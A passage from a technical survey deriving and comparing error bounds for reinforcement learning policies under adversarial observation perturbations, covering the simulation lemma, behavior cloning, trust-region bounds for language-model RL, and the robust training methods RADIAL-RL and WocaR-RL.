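The same mathematics answers an older question. Suppose a planner evaluates a policy in a model of the environment whose transition probabilities and rewards are slightly wrong. How far off can the predicted value be? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study efficient exploration. If the average rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, the next-state probabilities by at most ε_T in summed absolute difference, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the error is at most

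$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An observation attack takes this form if we treat the policy as part of the environment. The clean and attacked policies then each have their own state-to-state probabilities and average rewards. Their next-state probabilities differ by at most 2δ in total, and their average rewards by at most δ times the reward range. Substituting ε_R = δ and ε_T = 2δ into the lemma and multiplying by the range 2R_max gives 2R_max δ/(1−γ)². This confirms the corrected constant without using the two-policy theorem of Achiam and colleagues.

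The lemma has the same weakness at large errors, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed it. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, and after enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. At every step at least a fraction 1−ε_T/2 of the overlap survives, so after t steps at least (1−ε_T/2)^t remains. Their limit on the error is

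$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

With the same substitutions, this becomes exactly the coupling formula, and the overlap corresponds to the probability that the two runs are still together. The improvement comes from more careful accounting and requires no new assumption about the environment. Lobel and Parr also prove that the older lemma is the best linear approximation for small errors, which is consistent with the corrected bound touching the exact curve at δ = 0.

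The proof that no better limit exists uses two states that each lead back to themselves, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In the wrong model, the rewarding state leads to the other with probability ε_T/2 per step. Apart from the size of the rewards, this is the trap in the two-state example.

They also give an intuitive explanation. Discounting by γ is equivalent to having the task end with probability 1−γ after each step, and the error raises that probability. For an observation attack with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it rises from 0.01 to 0.0199 per step, so the agent can expect to keep earning its clean rewards for about 50 steps instead of about 100.

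### Copying an expert

Small errors also build up in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The expert corresponds to the clean policy and the imitator to the attacked one, but the imitator's mistakes come from limited training, not from an adversary.

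Suppose the expert and imitator are both deterministic and, on average, the imitator would choose a different action at a fraction ε of the T steps in an expert's episode. The probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is at most Tε. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R, disagreeing reduces it by at most R, so the imitator loses at most RTε on average. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals T and the limit is T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that some problems with only three states produce this quadratic growth.

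The error fraction ε is an average over the states the expert visits, while δ is a maximum over all states. The quadratic growth appears in both settings because there are up to T opportunities for a first mistake and up to T rewards to lose after it.

For a long time, researchers took this as proof that behavior cloning needs far more demonstrations on long tasks than interactive methods do. In interactive methods, the expert labels the states that the imitator reaches, and the loss grows only linearly with T if the expert could recover from any single wrong action while losing only a fixed amount of return. Foster and colleagues showed that the loss of behavior cloning can also grow linearly, even without that condition.

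Foster and colleagues improve the bound by measuring the imitator's error differently. The older analysis multiplies a per-step error rate by T. They instead train with the logarithmic loss, which adds up, over the whole episode, how improbable the expert's actions were under the imitator's policy. With enough demonstrations, this training limits the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert at any point in an episode, so there is no need to multiply a per-step rate by T. For n demonstrations and a set of N candidate policies, the lost return is at most a constant times R log(N)/n. If R is fixed, this bound does not depend on the horizon. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it grows linearly with T, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

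This result requires that the set of candidate policies contain the expert's policy, that the expert be deterministic, and that the imitator use the same parameters at every step. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then grows as T².

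Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the task length and scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator's loss on the walking task did not depend on the length, and on BeamRider it fell slightly as the task became longer.

This improvement does not carry over to attacks on observations. More demonstrations make an imitator's mistakes rarer over the whole episode, whatever its length. An adversary with a fixed perturbation set can use the full δ at every step, so the probability of at least one wrong action rises towards 1 as the episode grows. Restricting the adversary to a few attacks could restore a limit over the whole episode, but the state-adversarial MDP has no such restriction.

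### Long outputs from language models

Since late 2025, the squared horizon has been a practical concern in training language models by reinforcement learning. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, so a long chain of reasoning is an episode of thousands of steps. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

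Reinforcement learning for language models also involves two slightly different policies, because training uses responses from an earlier version of the model and the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains on it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further mismatch in models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the probability of a token may then fall from 0.9 to 0.001.

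The training software cannot directly measure how much a change to the model would improve the expected reward. Instead, it computes a surrogate, which estimates the improvement from the old model's responses and treats the change at each token separately. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that the error of such an estimate comes from cases where the old and new policies disagree at least twice. A response of T tokens contains T(T−1)/2 pairs of positions. If ε is the largest TV distance between the policies at any token and the reward lies between 0 and 1, each pair adds at most 4ε² to the error, so the classical bound is 2T(T−1)ε².

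Li and colleagues calculate the bound on the surrogate's error for a response of 4,096 tokens whose Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.0001 at each token. The bound is 1,677, which they call vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1. The same per-step divergence in a 100-step task would give a bound of 0.99.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with the same T(T−1) growth and notes that T plays a role similar to 1/(1−γ). The analogy with observation attacks is loose, because the square arises differently in the two cases. For attacks, it comes from combining each wrong action with the rewards after it. A language model that receives one reward at the end has no intermediate rewards to lose, and its square comes from pairs of changed tokens. By the coupling argument, the drop in expected reward is at most 1−(1−ε)^T,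 or about Tε when Tε is small. The figure of 1,677 describes how wrong the training estimate could be, not how much reward the model could lose.

Li and colleagues derive several smaller bounds on the surrogate's error. The table shows these bounds for T = 4,096, with the same Kullback–Leibler limit and a maximum TV distance of 0.005 per token. The classical bound is 839 here because the 0.005 maximum is lower than the 0.0071 maximum that the Kullback–Leibler limit alone guarantees.

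| Bound | Growth with T | Value | Additional information it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 839 | none |
| Coupling with a ceiling | T² for short responses, then T | 79.9 | none, but no probability may exceed 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | T^1.5 | 24.7 | a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token |
| Whole response | T | 4.1 | a TV distance of at most 0.05 between complete responses |

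Lobel and Parr repaired the simulation lemma with the same ceiling, which requires no information beyond the largest TV distance per token. The other improvements need additional information. Qi and colleagues also obtain a bound that grows linearly, by replacing the largest distance with the average distance along sampled responses.

The bound of 4.1 is more than the maximum reward of 1, so it guarantees nothing at these settings by the standard Li and colleagues apply to the classical bound. They still describe their guarantees as non-vacuous, noting that 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677. The bound would fall to about 0.82 if the distance between complete responses were 0.01 instead of 0.05.

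The Kullback–Leibler idea can also help with observation attacks if the clean policy is quite random. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and a false observation changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. The TV distance is 0.01, so two coupled runs first disagree after 100 steps on average. Yet the attacked sequence of 100 actions is not very unusual, because 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time look almost the same as 100 tosses of a fair one.

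The Kullback–Leibler divergence captures this because it adds up over the steps, and the TV distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. In this example the divergence is 0.0002 per step, so after 100 steps the TV distance between the two distributions over complete histories is at most √(100 × 0.0002/2) = 0.1, whereas coupling gives a bound of 0.63. Summed over 1,000 steps with R_max = 1, the loss is at most about 420, compared with 1,800 from coupling and a largest possible loss of 2,000.

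The same calculation gives no improvement in the two-state example. The clean policy never leaves G, so a single "leave" distinguishes the attacked run from the clean one. For δ = 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.01 per step, fifty times that of the coin-tossing policy with the same TV distance.

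## The worst state or the average visited state

The worst-state divergence δ is a maximum over every state, including states that no episode ever reaches. Suppose a driving policy is easy to mislead in one position, in a field far from any road. Then δ is 1 and Theorem 5 guarantees nothing, even if the car never leaves the road. A more useful bound weights each state by how often the clean policy visits it:

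$$V_\pi(s_0) - \tilde V_\pi(s_0) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D, \qquad \bar D = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, D(s)$$

Here D̄ is the average of D(s) over the clean policy's discounted visitation distribution. The bound is Theorem 2 of Andam and colleagues. It is never larger than the corrected worst-state bound, because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

The average over visited states appeared before Theorem 5, in the two-policy theorem of Achiam and colleagues. They point out that replacing it with a maximum gives earlier, looser results. Zhang and colleagues took the maximum when they applied the theorem to attacks. In the same year, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proved the averaged inequality for an expert and its imitator, with the correct constant 2R_max/(1−γ)².

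In 2025, Pedley and colleagues returned to the average for observation attacks because worst-case bounds "can be overly pessimistic". Their short proof starts from Theorem 5 and replaces the maximum with an expectation. That step doesn't follow, because averaging the gap over starting states still leaves the maximum on the right-hand side. The average has to come from the two-policy theorem, before the maximum is taken. They also keep the published constant, which is too small for the averaged bound too.

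### Why clean runs are enough

The average D̄ seems to leave out states that matter. It gives zero weight to states the clean policy never visits, but an attack may lead the agent into them, and the adversary may control the agent completely there.

This is safe because, in the coupling argument, the clean and attacked runs stay identical until their first disagreement, which must therefore happen in a state that the clean run has reached. The bound already includes the largest possible loss from then on, so nothing the adversary does later can add to it.

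The derivation takes two steps. Number the time steps from 0 and let s_t be the state of the clean run at step t. The probability that the first disagreement happens at step t is at most the average of D(s_t) over clean runs. A disagreement at step t costs at most 2R_max(γ^t + γ^{t+1} + …) = 2R_max γ^t/(1−γ). Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{gap}(s_0) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D(s_t)\big] = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D$$

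The last equality holds because the definition of d^π includes a factor of 1−γ, so the discounted sum of D(s_t) is D̄/(1−γ).

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the same argument for imitation learning. The proof assumes the maximum cost at every step after a mistake, so it requires the imitator's error rate only on states the expert visits.

Xu and colleagues derive the constant differently. They compare how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. The TV distance between these visit distributions is at most D̄/(1−γ), and a policy's value can change by at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times that distance. Substituting the first bound into the second gives the averaged bound.

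### One vulnerable state

To compare the two versions, add a crossing C to the two-state example. In both G and C, "stay" earns +1, and the next state is C with probability p and G otherwise. The adversary must show the true state in G, but in C it can show an observation that makes the agent choose "leave", which earns −1 and traps the agent in T forever. So D(C) = 1, while D(G) and D(T) are 0.

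A clean run that starts in G is in C with probability p at every later step. The discounted weight of C and the value of D̄ are therefore both γp. Under attack, the agent falls into the trap on its first visit to C. The table gives the results for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, where the clean value is 100 and the largest possible loss is 200.

| Chance of C per step | True gap | Averaged bound | Worst-state bound |
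|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 198 | 20,000 |

The worst-state bound is the same in every row because it does not depend on how rare C is. If the adversary also had full control in T, no number in the table would change, since the clean policy never visits T.

The averaged bound applies only to the starting state or starting distribution used to compute the average. An agent that starts in C falls into the trap immediately and loses 200. For this start, D̄ is about 0.0101, because the first step alone has a weight of 0.01, and the bound is 202. Theorem 5 covers all starting states, and replacing δ with D̄ gives up that coverage.

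The same starting state shows that D̄ cannot replace δ in the exact worst-case formula from the coupling argument. With D̄, the formula would give a limit of 101 for an agent that starts in C, about half the true loss. The formula requires the divergence to be at most δ at every step, but an average can be small even when the divergence at the first step is large. One can still cap the averaged bound at 2R_max/(1−γ).

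Averaging over visited states also tightens the bound when a decision occurs only once. In an example by Xu and colleagues, the agent makes one choice at the start and then earns either +1 or −1 at every later step. One policy picks the +1 branch with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.85. The TV distance at the start is 0.05, and for γ = 0.99 the values differ by 9.9. The averaged bound is 10, while the worst-state bound is 1,000. The first is smaller by a factor of the horizon because a state visited only at the start has a weight of 1−γ.

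### What a sample can prove

The true maximum δ, the true average D̄, and the average an engineer computes from a limited number of test episodes are three different quantities.

The true maximum of D(s) gives the strongest guarantee. It depends only on the policy and the perturbation sets, so the bound holds from any starting state and still holds if the environment's transition probabilities change, as long as R_max still covers the rewards. But test episodes cannot establish the maximum, however many are run, because an unseen state may have D(s) = 1. Establishing it requires a mathematical argument about the whole network. Pedley and colleagues use the size of the network's weights to limit how fast its output can change. This covers all states at once but, as they acknowledge, can be loose.

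A bound based on the true average holds only for one environment and one starting distribution. If the crossing appears once in 10,000 steps in a simulator but once in 100 on the road, the same policy's true gap rises from 1.96 to 99.5.

The sample average alone does not prove a bound on the loss. With p = 0.0001, ten clean episodes of 1,000 steps have about a 37% chance of never passing through C. In that case, the sample average is 0 and the formula gives a loss of 0.

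The bound requires an average with discounted weights. If the policy is vulnerable only in the first state of each episode, the discounted average is 0.01 and the bound is 200. Weighting 1,000 steps equally gives an average of 0.001 and a figure of 20, although the loss can reach 200. The action certification rate that Zhang and colleagues report also weights steps equally. It is the share of actions in test episodes that no allowed perturbation could have changed, so it does not directly give D̄.

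A sampling error term can turn the estimate into a statement that holds with high probability. First, one needs independent draws from the visitation distribution. If an engineer ends each clean episode with probability 1−γ at every step, including the first, the state in which it ends is such a draw. For n episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives with 95% confidence

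$$\bar D \le \hat D + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where D̂ is the sample average. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound multiplies this error term by 20,000. Keeping its contribution below 1, or 1% of the clean return in the example, takes about 600 million episodes.

Fewer episodes are needed when the sample contains no vulnerable state. If D(s) can only be 0 or 1, as for a deterministic policy, and all n draws give 0, then D̄ is below 3/n with 95% confidence, and about 60,000 episodes are enough.

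For such policies it is more efficient to check every state in an episode. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) proves that an imitator which agrees with the expert throughout a T-step episode with probability at least 1−ε loses at most εT. Similarly, if a clean episode avoids every vulnerable state with probability at least 1−ε, the clean and attacked runs can differ only in the remaining episodes, and the gap in return is at most 2R_max ε/(1−γ). This bound contains the horizon only once, so 600 clean episodes without a vulnerable state reduce it to about 1. Ending the episodes after 1,000 steps adds less than 0.01. The method doesn't help with a stochastic policy whose probabilities shift slightly in almost every state, because almost every episode then contains a vulnerable state.

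All these calculations need a proved upper limit on D(s) at each sampled state, because a search that finds no bad observations may have missed one. The test environment must also match the one in which the policy will operate, and the engineer must fix the policy before collecting the samples. The last condition doesn't hold during training, because the policy keeps changing.

### States collected by an earlier policy

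Training alternates between collecting episodes and updating the policy. The collected states therefore come from an earlier policy π_k, but the bound for the new policy π depends on the states that π would visit.

Suppose that π_k always stays in G, where the adversary can only show the agent the true state. After an update, the new policy takes a side road with probability 0.001 at each step. The side road also gives a reward of +1 per step, but a false observation there sends the agent into the trap. The old episodes contain only G, so the average of D(s) over them is 0, but for γ = 0.99 the true gap of the new policy is about 18.

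Corollary 1 of Andam and colleagues adds a term for this change of policy:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D(s)\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_k(\cdot|s))\big]\Big)$$

J is the expected return from the usual starting distribution, π^wc is the new policy under the strongest attack, and D(s) is computed for the new policy. Both averages use states that π_k visited, so one can estimate them from the episodes already collected.

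The proof goes from the new policy to the old one and then to the attacked one:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_k)\big] + \big[J(\pi_k) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

The averaged bound holds for any two policies, so it applies to each bracket with π_k as the reference. The first bracket contributes the distance between π and π_k. The second contributes the distance between π_k and π^wc, which is at most the distance from π_k to π plus the distance from π to π^wc. The distance between the old and new policies therefore appears twice.

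We can remove the factor of 2 by coupling three runs, one each of the earlier policy, the new policy and the attacked new policy. While all three choose the same actions, they pass through states that the earlier policy visits. In each of these states, the probability that they do not all agree is at most D(s) plus the TV distance between π and π_k. Assuming that every step from the first disagreement onwards loses the full reward range, we get the bound in Corollary 1 with half the extra term. In the side-road example, the true gap is 18, Corollary 1 gives a bound of 40, and the three-run version gives 20.

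Andam and colleagues leave the extra term out of their training objective. They rely on the usual limits on how much one update may change the policy, and they warn that keeping this term alongside the one for the attack could make the updates too cautious. They are open about the cost. One of their methods, RaC-SA, trains the policy to keep the loss under attack below a chosen tolerance. Their Proposition 5 shows that without the extra term the loss can exceed this tolerance by up to

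$$\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s), \pi_k(\cdot|s))\big]$$

For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the factor in front is 40,000. An average change of 0.005 in the action probabilities allows an excess of 200, the largest possible loss. The omission may be sensible for training, where the penalty only has to push the policy in a useful direction, but meeting the constraint doesn't prove the loss is below the tolerance.

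The extra term covers the change in visited states, but not the reuse of the same sample. Training lowers D(s) on precisely the states in the batch, so the average over that batch tends to be lower than the average over new states from the same source. Xu and colleagues calculate the price of such reuse in imitation learning. If a deterministic imitator, chosen from N candidate policies, matches a deterministic expert on all m sampled states, its true error rate is at most

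$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\beta)}{m}$$

with probability at least 1−β. The term ln N pays for having chosen the policy after seeing the sample, and for a policy fixed in advance it would be 0. Their argument carries over to attacks if D(s) is 0 or 1 and the sampling policy stays fixed during the update.

This term is very large for neural networks. A small network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 111,000. For the reuse term to add no more than 1 to the averaged bound at γ = 0.99, the sample would need about 2.2 billion independent states. Freezing the policy after training and running new clean episodes takes far less data, and it removes both the ln N term and the correction for the earlier policy.

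## Which action changes cost return

Averaging over visited states accounts for how often the agent is vulnerable, but D(s) still doesn't measure how much each change of action lowers the return. In the earlier driving example, a false observation moves 0.2 of probability away from steering left, half to going straight and half to steering right, so the TV distance is 0.2. If the expected returns are 10 for left, 9.9 for straight and 9.8 for right, the average return falls by 0.03. If steering right instead sends the car off a bridge, for a return of −50, the average falls by 6.01, although the TV distance is still 0.2.

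### The performance difference lemma

We measure how changing an action affects return using the action value Q_π(s,a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The advantage A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s) is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. Advantages average to 0 in every state when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

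Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, stated an exact formula for the difference in value between two policies, now called the performance difference lemma. Write π^wc for the attacked policy, and Q̃_π and Ã_π for its action values and advantages, which assume that the attack continues after the action. Applied to an attack, the lemma becomes

$$V_\pi(s_0) - \tilde V_\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \tilde A_\pi(s,a)$$

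The proof removes the attack one step at a time. If the agent observes the true state at the first step and is attacked from then on, it gains the average of Ã_π(s₀,a) over the clean policy's actions, compared with an agent attacked from the start. A second true observation adds γ times the average advantage in the state the agent reaches next. Removing the attack from every step makes the whole run clean, and the gains add up to the value gap. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* give the same recursion.

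Because the attacked policy's own advantages average to 0, we can subtract that average without changing anything:

$$V_\pi(s_0) - \tilde V_\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \big[\pi(a|s) - \pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s)\big]\, \tilde Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Each change in an action's probability is now multiplied by the return that follows the action. Swapping the two policies gives another exact version, which uses the attacked policy's state visits and the clean action values Q_π. Ordinary training estimates clean state visits and clean action values, but neither version combines the two.

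### From action values to a limit

Moving a probability of 0.1 from one action to another lowers the average return by 0.1 times the difference between their action values. The TV distance is the total probability moved, so at any state the average falls by at most D(s) times the spread of action values, meaning the highest minus the lowest. Taking the maximum over states gives

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s \Big[\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

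The same limit holds with Q̃_π in place of Q_π. All action values lie between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), so the spread is at most 2R_max/(1−γ). Substituting this maximum into the limit gives the corrected bound, 2R_max δ/(1−γ)². A smaller spread gives a tighter limit.

One can also multiply each state's divergence by that state's spread and take the maximum over states. The trap T then adds nothing to the limit, even if the adversary has full control there, because both actions in T have the same result and the spread is 0.

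### A mistake the agent can recover from

The original two-state example has the largest possible spread. With γ = 0.99, staying in G has value 100 and leaving has value −100. For δ = 0.01, the loss under attack is about 100.5 out of a possible 200.

Suppose T still gives −1 but sends the agent back to G after one step. The policy and the perturbation sets stay the same, so δ is still 0.01. The clean value of T rises to −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98, and leaving G is worth −1 + 0.99 × 98 = 96.02. The spread and the limit are therefore both only 3.98. Solving the attacked Bellman equation gives an actual loss of about 3.94.

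The corrected bound is 200 in both environments. Even the exact worst-case formula from the coupling argument gives 100.5 for both, because it assumes the agent loses the full reward range at every step after the first mistake. The table shows the effect of a longer horizon, with δ = 0.01 and R_max = 1.

| γ | Loss, permanent trap | Loss, return after one step | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
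| 0.9 | 1.83 | 0.377 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100.5 | 3.94 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,820 | 39.6 | 20,000 |

When the agent can recover from a wrong action, a horizon ten times longer makes the loss about ten times larger. A longer task gives the adversary more opportunities, but each mistake lowers the return by about 4 whatever the horizon, so the loss has one horizon factor instead of two. If no wrong action can lower the return by more than C in any state, the gap is at most Cδ/(1−γ). Interactive imitation learning relies on the same condition.

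### RADIAL-RL

Two well-known training methods already weight changes of action by how much return they lose. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, which trains on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. It computes the adversarial loss from lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed observations.

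RADIAL-PPO, the version for proximal policy optimization (PPO), is the one that matches the theory. PPO, a common training method, collects actions from the current policy, estimates their advantages and then makes the better actions more likely. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to prevent large updates. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with the least favorable one that an allowed observation could produce, which is the lower limit for an action with a positive advantage and the upper limit for one with a negative advantage. Training then raises the lowest probability of good actions and reduces the highest probability of bad ones.

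These limits apply to each action separately, so the probabilities they allow may not sum to 1. Suppose one false observation raises the probability of steering left to 0.5, another raises the probability of steering right to 0.5, and no false observation lowers the probability of going straight below 0.5. If going straight is the only good action, the worst-case probabilities of the three actions sum to 1.5, and the loss calculated from them is larger than any real attack could cause.

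The version for deep Q-networks, which estimate every action's value and pick the highest, uses the value lost by changing actions even more directly. It penalises the overlap between the range of the chosen action's value under perturbation and the range of each alternative's. Oikarinen and colleagues add a safety margin of half the difference between the two actions' unperturbed values to this overlap, then multiply the total by that difference. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 10 and a range of 8 to 12. An alternative with a value of 9.8 and a range up to 11.8 adds 0.78 to the loss, while one with a value of 5 and a range up to 9 adds 17.5. With the margin included, the overlaps are similar (3.9 and 3.5), but switching to the second alternative would lose far more value.

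### The advantage bound behind RADIAL-RL

Andam and colleagues connect the PPO version to the value gap. They return to the two-policy theorem and set the free function f to the clean value function V_π instead of 0. The adjusted reward then becomes, on average, the clean advantage. Their Theorem 3 is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\, a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar D$$

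The first term averages the clean advantages of the actions that the agent takes under attack. The RADIAL-PPO loss without clipping has the same form. Its actions come from the data-collecting policy, but weighting them by the probability ratio gives an average over the attacked policy's actions. The remaining differences are a factor of 1/(1−γ) and the loss's use of the data-collecting policy's states and advantages.

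The first term alone is not a bound, because it combines clean visits with clean advantages. Using it alone amounts to assuming that the attack changes one action and the agent then continues undisturbed. Suppose that in the recoverable example the agent has to choose "return" to get out of T. The clean policy always does, so leaving G still has a clean advantage of −3.98 and the first term is still 3.98. But if the adversary always makes the agent choose "wait", which gives −1 and keeps it in T, the agent never gets back to G. The loss is then 100.5, and the divergence term is what covers losses of this kind.

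Andam and colleagues use this decomposition to explain why adding a plain divergence penalty, as in SA-PPO, makes RADIAL-RL more robust. This is reasonable as motivation, because the penalty covers harm that the RADIAL loss does not measure. But Theorem 3 is weak as a numerical bound. In the permanent trap with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 200 and the divergence term is 39,600. The largest advantage can reach 2R_max/(1−γ), so the divergence term can contain three factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

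### A remainder quadratic in the divergence

A small change to the proof makes the divergence term much smaller when δ is small. The exact difference between the gap and the first term of Theorem 3 is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \big[d^\pi(s) - d^{\pi^{\text{wc}}}(s)\big] \sum_a \big[\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s) - \pi(a|s)\big]\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

This remainder is a product of two differences, one in visits and one in actions. The total difference in visits is at most 2γδ/(1−γ), and the sum over actions is at most 2δ max|A_π|. The remainder is therefore at most

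$$\frac{4\gamma\,\delta^2 \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Hessel and colleagues derive this expression from the performance difference lemma, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* has the same bound for policy updates. Andam and colleagues' bound lacks the second factor of δ because they replace the attacked policy's average advantage with the largest single advantage. Achiam and colleagues had pointed out that bounding the average advantage by the divergence restores this factor.

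This gain requires replacing rewards with advantages. The clean policy's advantages average to 0 in each state, so a policy close to it has an average advantage close to 0. But an attacked policy that is very close to the clean one can still have an average reward near R_max, so the proof of the corrected bound ends with a single factor of δ.

In both two-state environments, the quadratic remainder is 4γδ/(1−γ) times the first term, so with γ = 0.99 it is smaller than the first term only when δ is below about 0.0025. In trust-region methods, δ is the distance between successive policies, so taking a smaller step can meet such a condition. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses the bound this way to guarantee that raising the first term raises the return, as long as the policy changes little. Under attack, δ depends on the policy's sensitivity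 and the size of the perturbation set, so choosing a smaller step size does not make it small.

The quadratic version again depends on the worst state, because its second factor of δ is a maximum over states. In the example with "wait", the adversary has full control in T, so δ is 1 even though the clean policy never visits T. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) proves a remainder proportional to the square of the average divergence. However, it requires a reference distribution that gives every state some minimum weight, so a vulnerable state always contributes to the average. The constant is unspecified, so the result cannot be used to calculate a numerical bound.

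### WocaR-RL

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that a divergence penalty does not account for the consequences of changing an action. In their example, two routes home are both safe without an attack, but one passes so close to a bomb that a very small change of action can be fatal. Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates action values under attack and trains the policy to prefer actions that remain good.

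For a deterministic policy, let 𝒜_adv(s) be the set of actions that some observation in B(s) would trigger. The attacked action values satisfy

$$\tilde Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \tilde Q_\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the attacked Bellman equation with the minimum taken over the actions the adversary can trigger instead of over observations. Liang and colleagues bound the network's outputs to obtain a set that contains 𝒜_adv(s) but may also include actions the adversary cannot trigger. They then train a second network, the worst-attack critic, to satisfy the equation on transitions the agent has already collected. They therefore need no trained attacker and no extra episodes.

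The policy loss raises the probability of actions to which the critic gives a high value. A further penalty limits divergence, but multiplies it at each state by an importance weight,

$$w(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

which is exactly the spread in the limit derived above. In the game Pong, the state with the highest weight among those sampled shows the ball close to the agent's paddle, where a wrong move loses the point. In the state with the lowest weight, the choice of action hardly matters. PPO does not learn action values, so the PPO version substitutes the clean value of the state minus the lowest value that the worst-attack critic gives to any action there.

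### The bound meant for WocaR-RL

Theorem 4 of Andam and colleagues contains the WocaR-RL objective, rewritten with attacked advantages:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\, a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde A_\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar D$$

Using attacked advantages instead of attacked action values does not change the training gradient, because the two differ by an amount independent of the action.

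The theorem is correct but adds nothing to the averaged bound. By the performance difference lemma, its first term is exactly minus the value gap, so the inequality bounds the gap by minus itself plus twice the averaged bound. Adding the gap to both sides and halving gives the averaged bound again. The bound therefore comes entirely from the divergence term, and lowering the first term would increase the gap.

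WocaR-RL avoids this problem because each update holds the attacked advantages of the earlier policy π_k fixed and moves probability towards the actions with the highest ones. Theorem 5 in the same paper describes such an update better. With J̃ for the expected return under attack, it becomes

$$\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_k) \ge \sum_s d^{\pi_k}(s) \Big\{ \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \tilde A_{\pi_k}(s,a) - c\,\big[D(s) + \gamma D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_k(\cdot|s))\big] \Big\}$$

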